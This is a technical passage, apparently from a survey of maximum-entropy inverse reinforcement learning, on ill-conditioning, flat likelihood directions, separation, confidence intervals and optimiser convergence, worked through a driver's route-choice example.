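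Geyer considers exact flatness "merely a computational nuisance", because all the best-fitting parameters describe the same probability distribution. That is right for anyone who only wants the distribution, but it can mislead someone who reads the weights as motives, since the software may set to zero the weight on a feature the agent cares about. In the cyclist example, setting the weight on descents to zero gives a seemingly certain penalty of −2 on climbing, even if the cyclist minds only the descents.

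### Nearly flat: the four routes

On the driver's four routes, no nonzero combination of length and time is constant, so the kernel contains only the zero vector. The curvature matrix has 0.505 on the diagonal and 0.495 off it. Its eigenvectors are (1, 1), with eigenvalue 0.505 + 0.495 = 1, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue 0.505 − 0.495 = 0.01. The curvatures found earlier, 2 and 0.02, are twice these eigenvalues because each vector has squared length 2. The condition number κ is 100, and the correlation between length and time is 0.495/0.505, or 0.980.

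All the information about the difference between the two weights comes from routes C and D, where length and time differ slightly. Let C have counts (2 + d, 2 − d) and D have (2 − d, 2 + d), with d = 0.1 in the original example. The variance of each count is then (1 + d²)/2 and their covariance is (1 − d²)/2. The eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are the sum of these, 1, and their difference, d².

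| d | Curvature along (1, −1) | κ | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.980 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0.9998 |
| 0 | 0 | infinite | 1 |

Near the bottom of the table, small increases in correlation make the problem much worse. Going from 0.980 to 0.9998 multiplies κ by about a hundred. For two features of equal variance and positive correlation ρ, κ = (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ), so when ρ is close to 1, κ depends mainly on the size of 1 − ρ.

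When the recorded averages are (2, 2), L at weights (t, −t) along the ridge is exactly 2 log cosh(dt) below its peak. If d = 0, this drop is zero for every t, so weights of (50, −50) fit exactly as well as (0, 0). If d = 0.1, the drop grows from the 0.01 found earlier at t = 1 to 8.6 per trip at t = 50, which is enough to rule out those weights after one or two trips.

More data also helps when a direction is nearly flat. Information adds up over independent trips, so a hundred trips give as much information about the position along (1, −1) as one trip gives about the position along (1, 1). At d = 0.01, matching the information from that one trip takes ten thousand trips.

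Because the eigenvalue d² approaches zero smoothly, exact and near flatness are hard to tell apart on a computer. Suppose C and D both have true counts of (2, 2), but small surveying errors change them to (2.001, 1.999) and (1.999, 2.001). The direction is then no longer exactly flat, and κ is a million instead of infinite. The method now returns a single best estimate, but the split between length and time depends entirely on the surveying errors. Rolland and colleagues similarly warn about checking identifiability with estimated transition probabilities, because the rank of a matrix is very sensitive to small perturbations.

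Treating every eigenvalue below some threshold as zero is awkward because small eigenvalues, unlike the kernel, change with θ and can shrink as the policy becomes more predictable. They also change with the units of the features.

### Collinearity, low variance and units

If we multiply a feature's counts by c and divide its weight by c, the rewards and the model's predictions stay the same, but the curvature along that weight becomes c² times as large. A high condition number can therefore result from differences in feature scale, without any collinearity.

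On the four routes with counts (1, 1), (1, 3), (3, 1) and (3, 3), length and time are uncorrelated and κ is 1. If the analyst switches to a unit of length ten times as large, the lengths become 0.1 and 0.3, their variance falls from 1 to 0.01, and κ rises to 100. This is the same condition number as in the original example, although length and time are still uncorrelated. Switching back to the old unit returns κ to 1.

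The usual way to choose units is to standardise each feature, dividing it by its standard deviation so that its variance is 1. In the driver's original routes, length and time both have variance 0.505, so standardising divides them by the same number. The eigenvalues become 1.98 and 0.0198, and κ is still 100.

No other choice of units gives a smaller κ. If we multiply the time feature by c and leave length unchanged, the eigenvalues have sum 0.505(1 + c²) and product 0.01c². The square of the sum divided by the product equals κ + 2 + 1/κ, which increases with κ. This ratio is smallest at c = 1, so κ is too. With c = 10, κ rises to about 2,600.

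For two features, standardising gives the lowest condition number that any change of units can reach. This is a special case of a theorem by Forsythe and Straus, which Bradley and Murray (2011) restate in *Matrix-Free Approximate Equilibration* along with a more general theorem by van der Sluis. Van der Sluis's theorem implies that, for n features, standardising comes within a factor of n of the lowest condition number. *Optimal Preconditioning is a Geodesically Convex Optimization Problem* (2025) gives examples in which scaling a matrix to have ones on its diagonal, as standardising does, raises the condition number. It also describes how to find the best scaling by solving a convex optimisation problem.

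The choice of divisor also affects κ. *A hierarchical behavior prediction framework at signalized intersections* (2021), which fits a maximum-entropy model to human driving, normalises its features to the same magnitude before fitting. Features with the same magnitude can still have very different variances. Suppose one feature's count is 0 or 2 and another's is 1,000 or 1,002, with each value equally likely and the two features independent. Both variances are 1, so κ is 1. Dividing each feature by its average leaves the first unchanged but cuts the variance of the second to about one millionth, which turns a round likelihood peak into a narrow ridge. When transitions are random, the standard deviation across recorded trips also includes variation due to chance, so it is safer to take the scale from the diagonal of H.

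Some features have a low variance because the policy rarely uses them. Suppose that one trip in 25 offers a choice between a toll bridge and a free crossing that is otherwise just as good, and that the driver, who does not mind tolls, takes the bridge half the time. The action variance of the number of toll crossings is 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01. Rescaling the feature so that each crossing counts as ten raises its variance to 1.

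The rescaling helps the optimiser but adds no information about tolls. Changing the reward for one crossing from 0 to −1 lowers the mean log-likelihood by about 0.005, whether we write the change as 1 in the old weight or 0.1 in the new one. In a city where half of all trips could use a toll bridge, the same uncertainty about the toll reward would affect many more predictions.

### Flat relative to what

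Changing units rescales each feature separately. If we also mix the features, even the collinear example can have a condition number of 1. We can replace length and time with two new features, their sum and ten times their difference. On the driver's routes, both have a variance of 2 and their covariance is zero, so H is twice the identity. The driver, routes and data are unchanged, but to recover the weights on length and time, the analyst must add ten times the second new weight to the first to get one, and subtract it from the first to get the other. An error of 0.1 in the second weight therefore becomes an error of 1 in each of the original weights, in opposite directions.

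So whether a direction is too flat depends partly on which differences in reward the analyst cares about, and we can't judge it from κ or a small eigenvalue alone. Weights of (2.5, −2.5) make route C better than route D by one unit of reward, and weights of (0.25, 0.25) make route A better than route B by one unit. When the recorded averages are (2, 2), either change lowers L by 0.062. The data therefore constrain the comparison between C and D exactly as tightly as the comparison between A and B, even though the first lies along the nearly flat direction and the second along the steep one. Separating C from D by one unit takes a step ten times as large because their counts differ by a tenth as much.

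The conclusion changes if the weights will be used for other roads. Suppose one new road has length 4 and time 2, and another has length 2 and time 4. The weights (2.5, −2.5), which are only 0.062 worse in L, make the first road better than the second by ten units of reward. The direction (1, −1) is therefore very flat for an analyst who wants to compare these roads or to know whether the driver minds distance or delay, but not flat at all for one who only needs to rank the four routes the driver already uses.

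## How curvature vanishes as the learned policy becomes predictable

H is the covariance of the feature counts under the fitted policy, so it changes with the weights. Large weights make the choice of route almost certain. The feature counts then hardly vary from trip to trip, and the likelihood becomes nearly flat even in directions where it was sharply curved for an indifferent driver.

### One feature and two roads

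Curvature can vanish with a single feature. Suppose a driver chooses between a river road, where the feature count is 1, and an inland road, where it is 0. At β = 1, the driver takes the river road with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and the variance of the count is H = p(1 − p).

| Weight θ | Probability of river road | H |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.0066 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 |

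At a weight of 5, the driver takes the inland road about once in 150 trips, and at 10 about once in 22,000. A record of a hundred trips has no inland trips about half the time at a weight of 5 and almost always at 10, so it is hard to tell the two weights apart from such a record.

The four routes behave in the same way. At weights (−3, −3), the driver takes the short, fast route B 99.5 per cent of the time, and the eigenvalues of H are 0.0099 and 0.000099 instead of 1 and 0.01. Both have shrunk by the same factor, so κ is still 100 and does not reflect the change. κ can rise even when the features are uncorrelated. If a driver makes two independent choices like the one between the river and inland roads, with a weight of 0 on one feature and 5 on the other, κ is 0.25/0.0066, or about 38.

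### The effect of temperature

The soft-optimal policy depends on the weights only through θ/β, so lowering the temperature affects behaviour just as raising the weights does. Raising the temperature makes the policy approach a random walk, as *Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains. The curvature vanishes at both very low and very high temperatures. For a river-road weight of 1:

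| β | Probability of river road | H | Fisher information per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.525 | 0.025 | 0.0025 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 | 0.197 |
| 0.4 | 0.924 | 0.175 | 0.438 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.00045 | 0.0045 |

We learn little from a very random driver, because the weight barely affects the choice, and little from a very consistent one, because the choice is always the same. Each trip is most informative at a β of about 0.42, where the driver takes the river road 92 per cent of the time. *Human irrationality* (2021) argues more generally that noisy choices of this kind can be arbitrarily more informative about a reward than perfectly rational ones.

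Only θ/β affects behaviour, so an analyst cannot estimate the temperature β separately from the weights θ using demonstrations alone. Assuming β = 0.1 instead of 1 gives the same fit with weights a tenth as large. The assumption matters more when something else fixes the scale of the weights, such as when the analyst combines several kinds of human feedback. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), which studies that setting, finds that assuming people are more rational than they are is particularly harmful.

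### When no finite maximum exists

Suppose 99 of 100 recorded trips use the river road, and β is again 1. The likelihood peaks where p = 0.99, at θ = ln 99 = 4.60. H there is 0.0099 per trip, so the total information from the 100 trips is 0.99. The standard error is one over the square root of that total, or about 1.0.

If all 100 trips use the river road, L(θ) = −log(1 + e^(−θ)). L rises towards zero as θ grows but never reaches it, so no finite weight maximizes it. Fitting software usually returns a number anyway, because L soon becomes so flat that the search stops. *Bounded-memory adjusted scores estimation in generalized linear models with large data sets* (2023) calls such numbers "mere artefacts". It also reports infinite estimates in a regression with about 5.5 million observations, so a large dataset does not rule them out.

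Gleave and Toyer point out that the entropy bonus lets the model account for a demonstrator's suboptimal actions as random mistakes. The rate of these mistakes determines the size of the weights, so the size of the weights is undetermined if the demonstrator never makes a mistake.

With several features and deterministic transitions, whether a finite maximum exists depends on the set of average feature counts that mixtures of trajectories can produce. For the four routes, this set is the thin diamond with the routes at its corners. *Maximum likelihood estimation for discrete exponential families and random graphs* (2019) restates Barndorff-Nielsen's criterion that a finite maximum exists if and only if φ̂ lies in the relative interior of this set, meaning inside it and not on its edge. If the features are exactly collinear, the diamond collapses to a line segment, and φ̂ must lie strictly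 between its ends.

If φ̂ is on the edge, there is a direction v for which no trajectory has v · φ(τ) above v · φ̂ and some have it below. Moving the weights along v shifts probability away from those lower trajectories, so L keeps rising. If φ̂ is inside, then for every direction v in which the counts vary, some trajectories have v · φ(τ) above v · φ̂. Far enough along v, these trajectories have nearly all the probability and L falls. Geyer calls v a direction of recession if L never falls along it, and proves that a maximum exists if and only if L is constant along every direction of recession.

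Suppose half the recorded trips use route B and half use C, which puts φ̂ on an edge of the diamond. L then keeps rising as the weights grow in the direction (0.9, −1.1). At weights (9, −11), the model gives A and D a combined probability of less than 2 per cent. Taken literally, these weights describe a driver with a strong liking for distance and a strong dislike of delay, although even an indifferent driver has a 12 per cent chance of producing a five-trip record with no finite estimate. The earlier record split evenly between C and D also leaves out two routes, but its estimate is finite because φ̂ is at the centre of the diamond.

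An exactly optimal demonstrator always causes this problem if the reward makes some policies better than others. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (2018) shows that an optimal policy's feature expectations lie on the boundary of the set of achievable feature expectations.

### Separation in logistic regression

The choice between the river and inland roads is a small logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of predictors. Albert and Anderson (1984), in *On the existence of maximum likelihood estimates in logistic regression models*, proved that at least one estimate is infinite exactly when the data are separated. Separation is complete if some weighted sum of the predictors classifies every observation correctly, and quasi-complete if it does so except for ties. *Overlapped We Stand, Separated We Fall* (2026) reports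 quasi-complete separation in data on visits to Lake Somerville. Everyone who paid the annual user fee visited that year, so the estimated effect of paying it is infinite.

*The Geometry of Existence and Uniqueness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Sablica, Hornik and Rusch, 2026) extends the criterion to choices among many options. For each of our driver's trips, we subtract the feature counts of each rejected route from those of the chosen route. The likelihood has no finite maximizer if some direction v satisfies v · d ≥ 0 for every such difference d and v · d > 0 for at least one. We can check this with a single linear program before fitting.

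Random transitions can also leave the causal-entropy loss without a finite minimum, because they can move φ̂ outside the set of averages that policies can achieve. A finite minimum exists only if φ̂ lies in the relative interior of that set. In the earlier example, the agent adds 0 or 1 to a count and the environment adds +1 or −1, so policies can achieve averages from 0 to 1. With a true weight of 2 and ten demonstrations, the recorded average is at or beyond one of these limits about 43 per cent of the time. The likelihood of the recorded actions does not include the randomness of the transitions. It lacks a finite maximum only when the agent makes the same choice all ten times, which happens about 28 per cent of the time.

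Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour restrict the weights to a ball of fixed radius, which guarantees that a minimum exists. But if all 100 trips use the river road, the estimate equals the radius.

### How fast the curvature can change

For the two roads, the derivative of H with respect to θ is p(1 − p)(1 − 2p). Since 1 − 2p lies between −1 and 1, the absolute value of this derivative never exceeds H. Changing the weight by δ therefore multiplies H by at least e^(−|δ|) and at most e^(|δ|). Between weights of 5 and 10, H falls by a factor of 146, close to the maximum possible factor of e^5 ≈ 148.

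This bound on the third derivative of the loss by a multiple of the second is called pseudo-self-concordance. Bach (2009) developed it in *Self-concordant analysis for logistic regression* because the logistic loss fails an older condition, self-concordance, which bounds the third derivative by twice the 3/2 power of the second. That bound becomes too small when the curvature is close to zero.

The bound extends to many features because the second derivative of log Z limits the third. Along a direction v, the second derivative is the variance of v · φ(τ), and the third is the average cubed deviation of v · φ(τ) from its mean. If no deviation is larger than R, the third derivative is at most R times the second. *FIRAL* (2024) uses the same argument for logistic regression with several classes.

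Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a version for the causal-entropy loss that also covers random transitions. If the vector of feature advantages summed along any trajectory has length at most B, then H changes by at most a factor of e over a step of length β/B. With deterministic transitions and a fixed start, the summed advantages equal the trajectory's counts minus their average. On the four routes, B can therefore be 2.83, the length of the diamond. At β = 1, this means the curvature in any direction changes by at most a factor of e within a distance of 0.35. This bound is loose near (0, 0), where a step of that length along (−1, −1) lowers both eigenvalues by only 6 per cent.

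A quadratic approximation treats H as constant, so we can safely rely on it only within a distance β/B of the minimum. For a step Δ within that distance, the loss rises by between 0.37 and 0.72 times Δ′HΔ, compared with 0.5 times in the quadratic approximation. The guaranteed distance shrinks in proportion to the temperature β.

Bach also derives a test that guarantees a finite minimum when it passes. For the two roads, it passes if the gradient is no larger than half of H. When all 100 trips use the river road, the gradient at θ = 10 is only 0.000045, which looks like convergence, but it exceeds half of H, which is 0.000023. The test correctly fails at every weight in this case, because there is no finite minimum.

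### Confidence intervals near certainty

The usual 95 per cent confidence interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on the quadratic approximation. For 99 trips out of 100, it runs from 2.63 to 6.56. We can instead keep every weight whose total log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum, which gives 3.10 to 7.46. Both ends of the usual interval are too low because the log-likelihood's curvature increases towards zero and decreases at larger weights.

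If all 100 trips use the river road and the software stops at θ = 10, the standard error is 15. If it stops at θ = 15, the standard error is 181. The ratio of estimate to standard error falls from 0.67 to 0.08, so the feature appears to have no effect, even though every trip is evidence of an effect in the same direction. *Mean and median bias reduction* (2021) describes the same pattern in a model for ordered categories.

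The ratio misleads even when the estimate is finite. *On the Hauck-Donner Effect in Wald Tests* (Yee, 2020) studies how the ratio can fall as the estimate moves further from zero. In our example, it peaks at 6.63 for 92 river trips out of 100 and drops to 4.57 for 99. The likelihood-ratio statistic, which is twice the gap in total log-likelihood between the best weight and zero, rises from 83 to 127 over the same range.

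When the likelihood has no finite maximum, Geyer proposes a one-sided interval that starts at the weight where the observed record has a 5 per cent probability. For 100 river trips out of 100, the interval runs from 3.49 to infinity. For five river trips out of five, the estimate is also infinite, but the interval starts at 0.20, a very weak preference for the river.

### Distinguishing predictability from collinearity

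Geyer notes that a nearly singular information matrix can mean either that the maximum doesn't exist or that the predictors are nearly collinear. Suppose 100 trips on the four routes have average counts of (2, 2). The curvature along the ridge is 0.01, so the standard error in that direction is 1.0, the same as for 99 river trips out of 100. Along the ridge, the quadratic and likelihood intervals agree and extend 1.96 either side of zero, so it is unclear whether the driver prefers to avoid distance or delay. For the river road, both intervals are well above zero, so the driver clearly prefers it and only the strength of the preference is uncertain.

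An analyst can tell the two cases apart by recomputing H at θ = 0. The curvature for the river road returns to 0.25, while that along the ridge is still 0.01. To measure a strong preference, the analyst needs choices in which the feature differs less. If two roads differ by 0.2 in the feature instead of 1, a driver with a weight of 5 takes the preferred one 73 per cent of the time, and one with a weight of 10 takes it 88 per cent.

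## Slow convergence of gradient methods

Curvature also determines how long it takes to find the best weights. The simplest search is gradient descent on the loss. It starts from some initial weights, often zero, and repeatedly applies

θ_new = θ + η (φ̂ − E_θ[φ(τ)]),

where the step size η is a positive number. Each step raises the weight on a feature if the demonstrations contain more of it than the model predicts, and lowers it if they contain less.

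### How the error shrinks

Let θ* be the weights at the minimum and e = θ − θ* the current error. The gradient is zero at θ*, and H is the rate at which it changes with the weights, so close to θ* the gradient of the loss is approximately He. One step therefore changes the error to

e_new = e − ηHe = (I − ηH)e.

If e points along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue λ, then He = λe and the step multiplies the error by 1 − ηλ. Any other error is a sum of such components, and each shrinks at a rate set by its eigenvalue.

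For the indifferent driver with four routes, the eigenvalues are 1 along (1, 1) and 0.01 along (1, −1). Gradient ascent with a step size of 1 removes the error along (1, 1) in one step but multiplies the error along (1, −1) by only 0.99 per step. Reducing the error along (1, −1) to a hundredth of its initial size takes 459 steps.

A larger step size helps only a little. With a step size above 2, the error along (1, 1) grows because each step overshoots the optimum by more than the previous error. The best fixed step size, 2/(1 + 0.01) or about 1.98, multiplies the two components of the error by −0.98 and 0.98 at each step, so a hundredfold reduction takes 231 steps. Searching for the best step size at every iteration doesn't improve the worst case. *A Comparison of Algorithms for Maximum Entropy Parameter Estimation* (Malouf, 2002) explains that each new direction is then perpendicular to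 the last, so the search zigzags towards the optimum.

Momentum speeds up convergence by adding a fraction of the previous step to each new one, so small gradients in a constant direction build up and alternating gradients largely cancel. With the best settings for the four routes, a step size of 3.31 and a momentum fraction of 0.67, the error eventually shrinks by a factor of (√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1) = 0.82 per step. At that rate, a hundredfold reduction takes roughly 23 steps. Starting from rest, the component along (1, −1) needs 33 because momentum takes time to build up.

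The difference between the methods grows as routes C and D become more alike. In this table, d is again the amount by which their lengths and times differ from 2, and the momentum column uses the eventual rate:

| d | κ | Steps with η = 1 | Steps with best fixed η | Steps with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 17 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 459 | 231 | 23 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 46,050 | 23,026 | 231 |

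The best settings depend on the largest and smallest eigenvalues, which the analyst rarely knows in advance and which change during the fit. Near weights of (−3, −3), where the driver nearly always takes route B, both eigenvalues are about a hundredth of their values at zero. With a step size of 1, the fit would then need roughly 46,500 steps, even though κ is still 100.

### The cost of a step

Each gradient step requires the average feature counts under the current weights, and computing them means solving a planning problem. This is trivial for four routes, but for the Pittsburgh taxis a full gradient requires solving a separate planning problem over the whole road network for each destination.

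Neu and Szepesvári (2007), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, call this need to plan many times a significant barrier for IRL methods in general. They suggest updating the weights and the policy side by side, since a small change in the weights usually changes the solution only slightly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour analyse such a scheme for the causal-entropy loss. With a suitable algorithm for the policy updates, the weights averaged over K rounds have a loss within order 1/√K of the minimum.

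That guarantee does not depend on κ, but it bounds the excess loss, which can be small even when the error in the weights is large. An excess loss of ε allows an error of about √(2ε/λ) along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, which is ten times as large along (1, −1) as along (1, 1). If ε falls as 1/√K, halving the bound on the error in the weights takes sixteen times as many rounds.

Approximating the gradient also saves time. Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin (2012), in *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, maximised the likelihood of the recorded actions under a model in which the agent usually picks the action with the highest value. They computed the derivatives of the action values with respect to the weights in three ways. In a grid world with 100 features, an iteration took 2.98 seconds with a full recursion, 1.14 seconds when they assumed that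 a slight change in the reward leaves the policy unchanged, and 0.48 seconds with a single step of the recursion.

Ratia and colleagues also tested a sailing problem with six features, 5,120 demonstrations and 100 iterations. All three versions of the likelihood method matched the expert's total reward of −11.76, taking 332, 53 and 35 seconds. Matching the expert's policy by least squares gave total rewards between −416 and −2,035, and a method that matches feature expectations gave between −395 and −16,814. They attribute most of these losses to a few wrong actions, such as sailing against the wind. The comparison supports the likelihood objective and the faster gradient computations, but they did not vary the correlation between features. A flat direction increases the number of steps, even if faster gradient computations make each step take less time.

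### Why an unfinished run can look finished

Suppose the weights are off by 1 along the flat direction, at about (0.71, −0.71) instead of (0, 0). The gradient there has length only 0.01. The loss is 0.005 nats (units of natural log-likelihood) per demonstration above its minimum, so the probability the model gives a typical recorded trip is only half a per cent lower than it would be at the minimum. A program that stops once the gradient falls to 0.01 would stop there. A program that monitors the loss would record a drop of only 0.0001 in the next step.

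Malouf's experiments used a common stopping rule, which ends the run when the log-likelihood changes by less than one part in ten million between iterations. With a step size of 1 on the original four routes, this rule would stop gradient descent at an error of about 0.04 along (1, −1). With d = 0.01, it would stop at an error of about 3.7 because progress is much slower.

Malouf compared optimisers on maximum-entropy models of language, which have the same exponential form as the trajectory model but a separate Z for each context. On a task of selecting sentences for summaries, with 198,467 features, steepest ascent met the stopping rule after 1,094 iterations and a quasi-Newton method after 63. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the fitted model and the training data was 44 times as large for steepest ascent as for the quasi-Newton method. Because the likelihood has no local maxima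 below the global one, the gap shows that steepest ascent stopped too soon.

A more reliable check also uses the curvature. If g is the gradient, H⁻¹g estimates the remaining error in the weights, and ½g′H⁻¹g estimates the remaining excess loss. For the driver above, these estimates are 1 and 0.005. The first matters more for interpreting the weights. Reducing it far below the statistical uncertainty, which is also 1.0 in this direction for 100 trips, gains little.

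### Early stopping as hidden shrinkage

Stopping a run too early leaves a systematic error. When a run starts from zero with a step size of 1, the component along (1, −1) reaches a fraction 1 − 0.99^k of its final value after k steps. This is only 39.5 per cent after 50 steps, whereas the component along (1, 1) reaches its final value in the first step.

Penalising large weights has almost the same effect as stopping early. Adding α/2 times the squared length of θ to the loss shrinks the component along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ to λ/(λ + α) of its unpenalised value. With α = 0.0153, the component along (1, −1) shrinks to 39.5 per cent and the component along (1, 1) to 98.5 per cent. For 100 trips, this penalty is equivalent to a Gaussian prior on each weight with mean zero and standard deviation 0.81. An analyst who stops after 50 steps is therefore assuming roughly this prior, perhaps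 without knowing it.

The effect on interpretation can be considerable. Suppose the recorded averages are those of the driver who dislikes length and ignores time, so the best-fitting weights are (−1, 0). Gradient descent from zero, again with a step size of 1, gives:

| Steps | Weight on length | Weight on time | Loss above minimum (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.54 | −0.46 | 0.0017 |
| 50 | −0.66 | −0.34 | 0.0009 |
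| 100 | −0.77 | −0.23 | 0.0004 |
| 500 | −0.99 | −0.01 | below 0.00001 |

After ten steps, the driver seems to dislike distance and delay almost equally, although the fit is nearly perfect. Early stopping spreads the weight across collinear features even if the agent doesn't care about all of them.

Shrinkage can still help with prediction, because it also holds back weights that mostly reflect noise. In Malouf's summary task, steepest ascent was right on 96.3 per cent of new cases, while the quasi-Newton method, which fit much more closely, was right on 95.5 per cent. On a text-chunking task the figures were 26.7 and 23.8 per cent. But a poorer fit does not always improve prediction. Iterative scaling, an older method that adjusts each weight by comparing recorded and predicted counts, got at most 14.2 per cent on the chunking task, although its fit was between those of the other two methods.

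The gradient of the trajectory likelihood is zero along an exactly flat direction, so the weights never change in that direction. If the analyst starts from random weights, that part of the final estimate keeps its random starting value.

Random transitions can make this worse. Suppose it rained on 40 per cent of the recorded trips, although the true chance is 35 per cent. No weight on the rain feature can close this gap, so under the causal-entropy loss each step of size 1 raises that weight by 0.05, or about 23 after 459 steps. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prevent this drift by projecting the weights and the recorded counts onto the directions that have curvature. They compute the projection only once, because these directions are the same at all weights.

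### Rescaling and quasi-Newton methods

Preconditioning can speed up gradient descent by multiplying the gradient by a matrix P before each step. Each step then multiplies the error by I − ηPH. If P is the inverse of H, all the eigenvalues of PH are 1, and a single step with η = 1 removes the error in every direction.

Standardising the features is equivalent to using a diagonal P whose entries are one over each feature's variance. It takes little computation and corrects for badly chosen units. If the analyst records time in a unit a tenth as large, making κ about 2,600, a hundredfold reduction takes about 12,000 steps at the safe step size of one over the largest eigenvalue. Standardising brings this back to 459 steps, but no lower.

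Quasi-Newton methods can also correct for correlations between features, by comparing gradients at successive points to estimate the inverse curvature. If the weights move by 1 along (1, −1) and the gradient changes by 0.01, the inverse curvature in that direction is 100, and the next step can multiply the gradient there by 100. The limited-memory version, L-BFGS, stores only the last few changes in the weights and gradient. Malouf says between 3 and 10 are enough in practice, which keeps memory use low even with hundreds of thousands of features.

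On the text-chunking task, which had 264,142 features, a limited-memory method of this kind needed 421 evaluations of the likelihood and its gradient and took 40 minutes. Steepest ascent needed 14,527 evaluations and took nearly 24 hours. This difference would matter even more in IRL, where each evaluation involves planning. Malouf describes all four of his datasets as "badly ill-conditioned", so they are a reasonable guide to problems with collinear features. Minka's *A Comparison of Numerical Optimizers for Logistic Regression* compares eight algorithms, but Malouf warns that results from an early version may not carry over, because its test data were randomly generated and had only 100 to 500 dimensions.

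Snoswell and colleagues fitted their maximum-entropy models with L-BFGS-B, a variant of L-BFGS that allows limits on the weights. Exact gradients, which they also provide, are particularly useful for this type of method because it estimates curvature from changes in the gradient. Along (1, −1), a change of 1 in the weights changes the gradient by only 0.01. If approximate planning or sampling adds an error of the same size, the estimated curvature could be double its true value or zero.

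### Newton steps from feature advantages

Newton's method uses H itself instead of an estimate from past gradients. For the causal-entropy loss, one iteration could work as follows:

1. Solve the planning problem at the current weights to get the soft-optimal policy and its average feature counts.
2. Compute H from the feature advantages of this policy.
3. Find the step Δ that solves HΔ = φ̂ − E_θ[φ(τ)].
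4. Add Δ to the weights, or a shorter step in the same direction if the full one does not reduce the loss enough.

The second item requires no further planning, because it only evaluates the policy already found in the first. Villin and colleagues estimate H in this way from sampled trajectories and one policy evaluation, and report that planning still takes up most of their algorithm's computation. They use H to choose the environment for the next demonstration, but the same calculation would also work for Newton steps.

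For the driver whose best-fitting weights are (−1, 0), Newton's method goes from zero to (−0.85, −0.07) in one step and (−0.995, −0.003) in two. After three steps it is within 0.0001 of the best-fitting weights, whereas gradient descent takes about 500 steps to get within 0.01. Estimating H from sampled trips slows Newton's method somewhat. With 100 sampled trips near zero weights, the estimated curvature along (1, −1) is typically within about 10 per cent of its true value, so a step still removes about nine-tenths of the error in that direction.

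Full Newton steps can fail when the policy is too predictable. Suppose the best weight in the choice between the river and inland roads is 1, but the search starts at 10. The curvature at 10 is only 0.000045, and dividing the gradient by it gives a step of about −5,900. Shortening the step until it lowers the loss prevents this overshoot. A more conservative rule limits each step to β/B, which is 1 for this choice at β = 1. Within that distance, the curvature is guaranteed to change by no more than a factor of e.

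Recent IRL algorithms use curvature in different ways. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) updates its estimate with a Newton step as new trajectories arrive, and carries forward an inverse Hessian that acts as an adaptive step size, so it doesn't have to refit all the earlier data. *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (2025) instead finds each change in the weights by minimising the likelihood loss over a set of alternative trajectories, weighting each by its probability relative to the demonstration under the current weights. A single update can therefore move much further along a flat direction than a gradient step.

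*Efficient Hypergradient Descent for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats planning as an inner optimisation and differentiates through its solution, which requires the curvature of the planning problem with respect to the policy's parameters. If the policy class contains the exact solution, the curvature there equals the temperature times the average outer product of the trajectory score with itself, so the second derivatives of the policy drop out. This matrix describes the policy's parameters, so the reward weights may still be hard to find when the inner problem is well-conditioned.

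### Natural gradients and redundant parameters

Natural gradient methods measure a step by how much it changes the policy rather than the weights, so two weight vectors that produce nearly the same policy are close together even if their entries differ greatly. If we measure the change in policy with the Fisher information matrix, the natural gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by the inverse of that matrix. For the causal-entropy loss, H is β times the Fisher information, so the natural gradient points in the same direction as a Newton step, and at β = 1 the two are identical.

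Neu and Szepesvári brought natural gradients to IRL in 2007 because the mapping from reward parameters to policies is "highly redundant". Their loss is the squared difference between the learner's and the expert's action probabilities, weighted by how often the expert visits each state, so it is not a likelihood. They measure distance between policies by the sum of squared differences in action probabilities. If changing the reward parameters in some direction leaves the policy unchanged, their distance matrix is singular. They then use a pseudo-inverse, which inverts the matrix in the other directions, so the update has no component in this one.

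They tested the method on 10-by-10 grids in which moves succeeded 70 per cent of the time. The reward was a random linear combination of five features, and the learner usually saw ten trajectories of 100 steps each. Neu and Szepesvári compared natural gradients with plain gradients, with RPROP, which adapts a separate step size for each weight, and with Abbeel and Ng's max-margin method. All ran for 100 iterations. In a second test, they multiplied the features by a random invertible matrix with entries between 0 and 1. The new features could still express the true reward, but each was a positive mixture of the same five originals, which tends to make them correlated. In a third, they added random noise to the features. The mean errors were:

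| Features | Natural gradient | RPROP | Plain gradient | Max-margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0051 | 0.0130 | 0.0011 | 0.0473 |
| Mixed | 0 | 0.0110 | 0.0256 | 0.0702 |
| Noisy | 0.0163 | 0.0197 | 0.1377 | 0.2473 |

Plain gradients had the lowest error on the original features, but mixing the features raised that error by a factor of 23. According to Neu and Szepesvári, plain gradient descent slowed down but eventually reached good solutions, as the error recursion predicts. Mixing hardly affected natural gradients, and RPROP also performed well, although separate step sizes cannot fully correct for correlations. The results with noisy features are harder to interpret, because those features could no longer express the true reward and the squared loss may have local minima.

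Max-margin's performance suffered for a different reason. It matches feature expectations by Euclidean distance, so changing the features' scale changes which mismatches count as large. It is therefore guaranteed to perform nearly as well as the expert only if the learner knows the correct scale. When maximizing the likelihood, rescaling the features changes the search path but not the policy at the maximum.

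### What a faster optimiser cannot add

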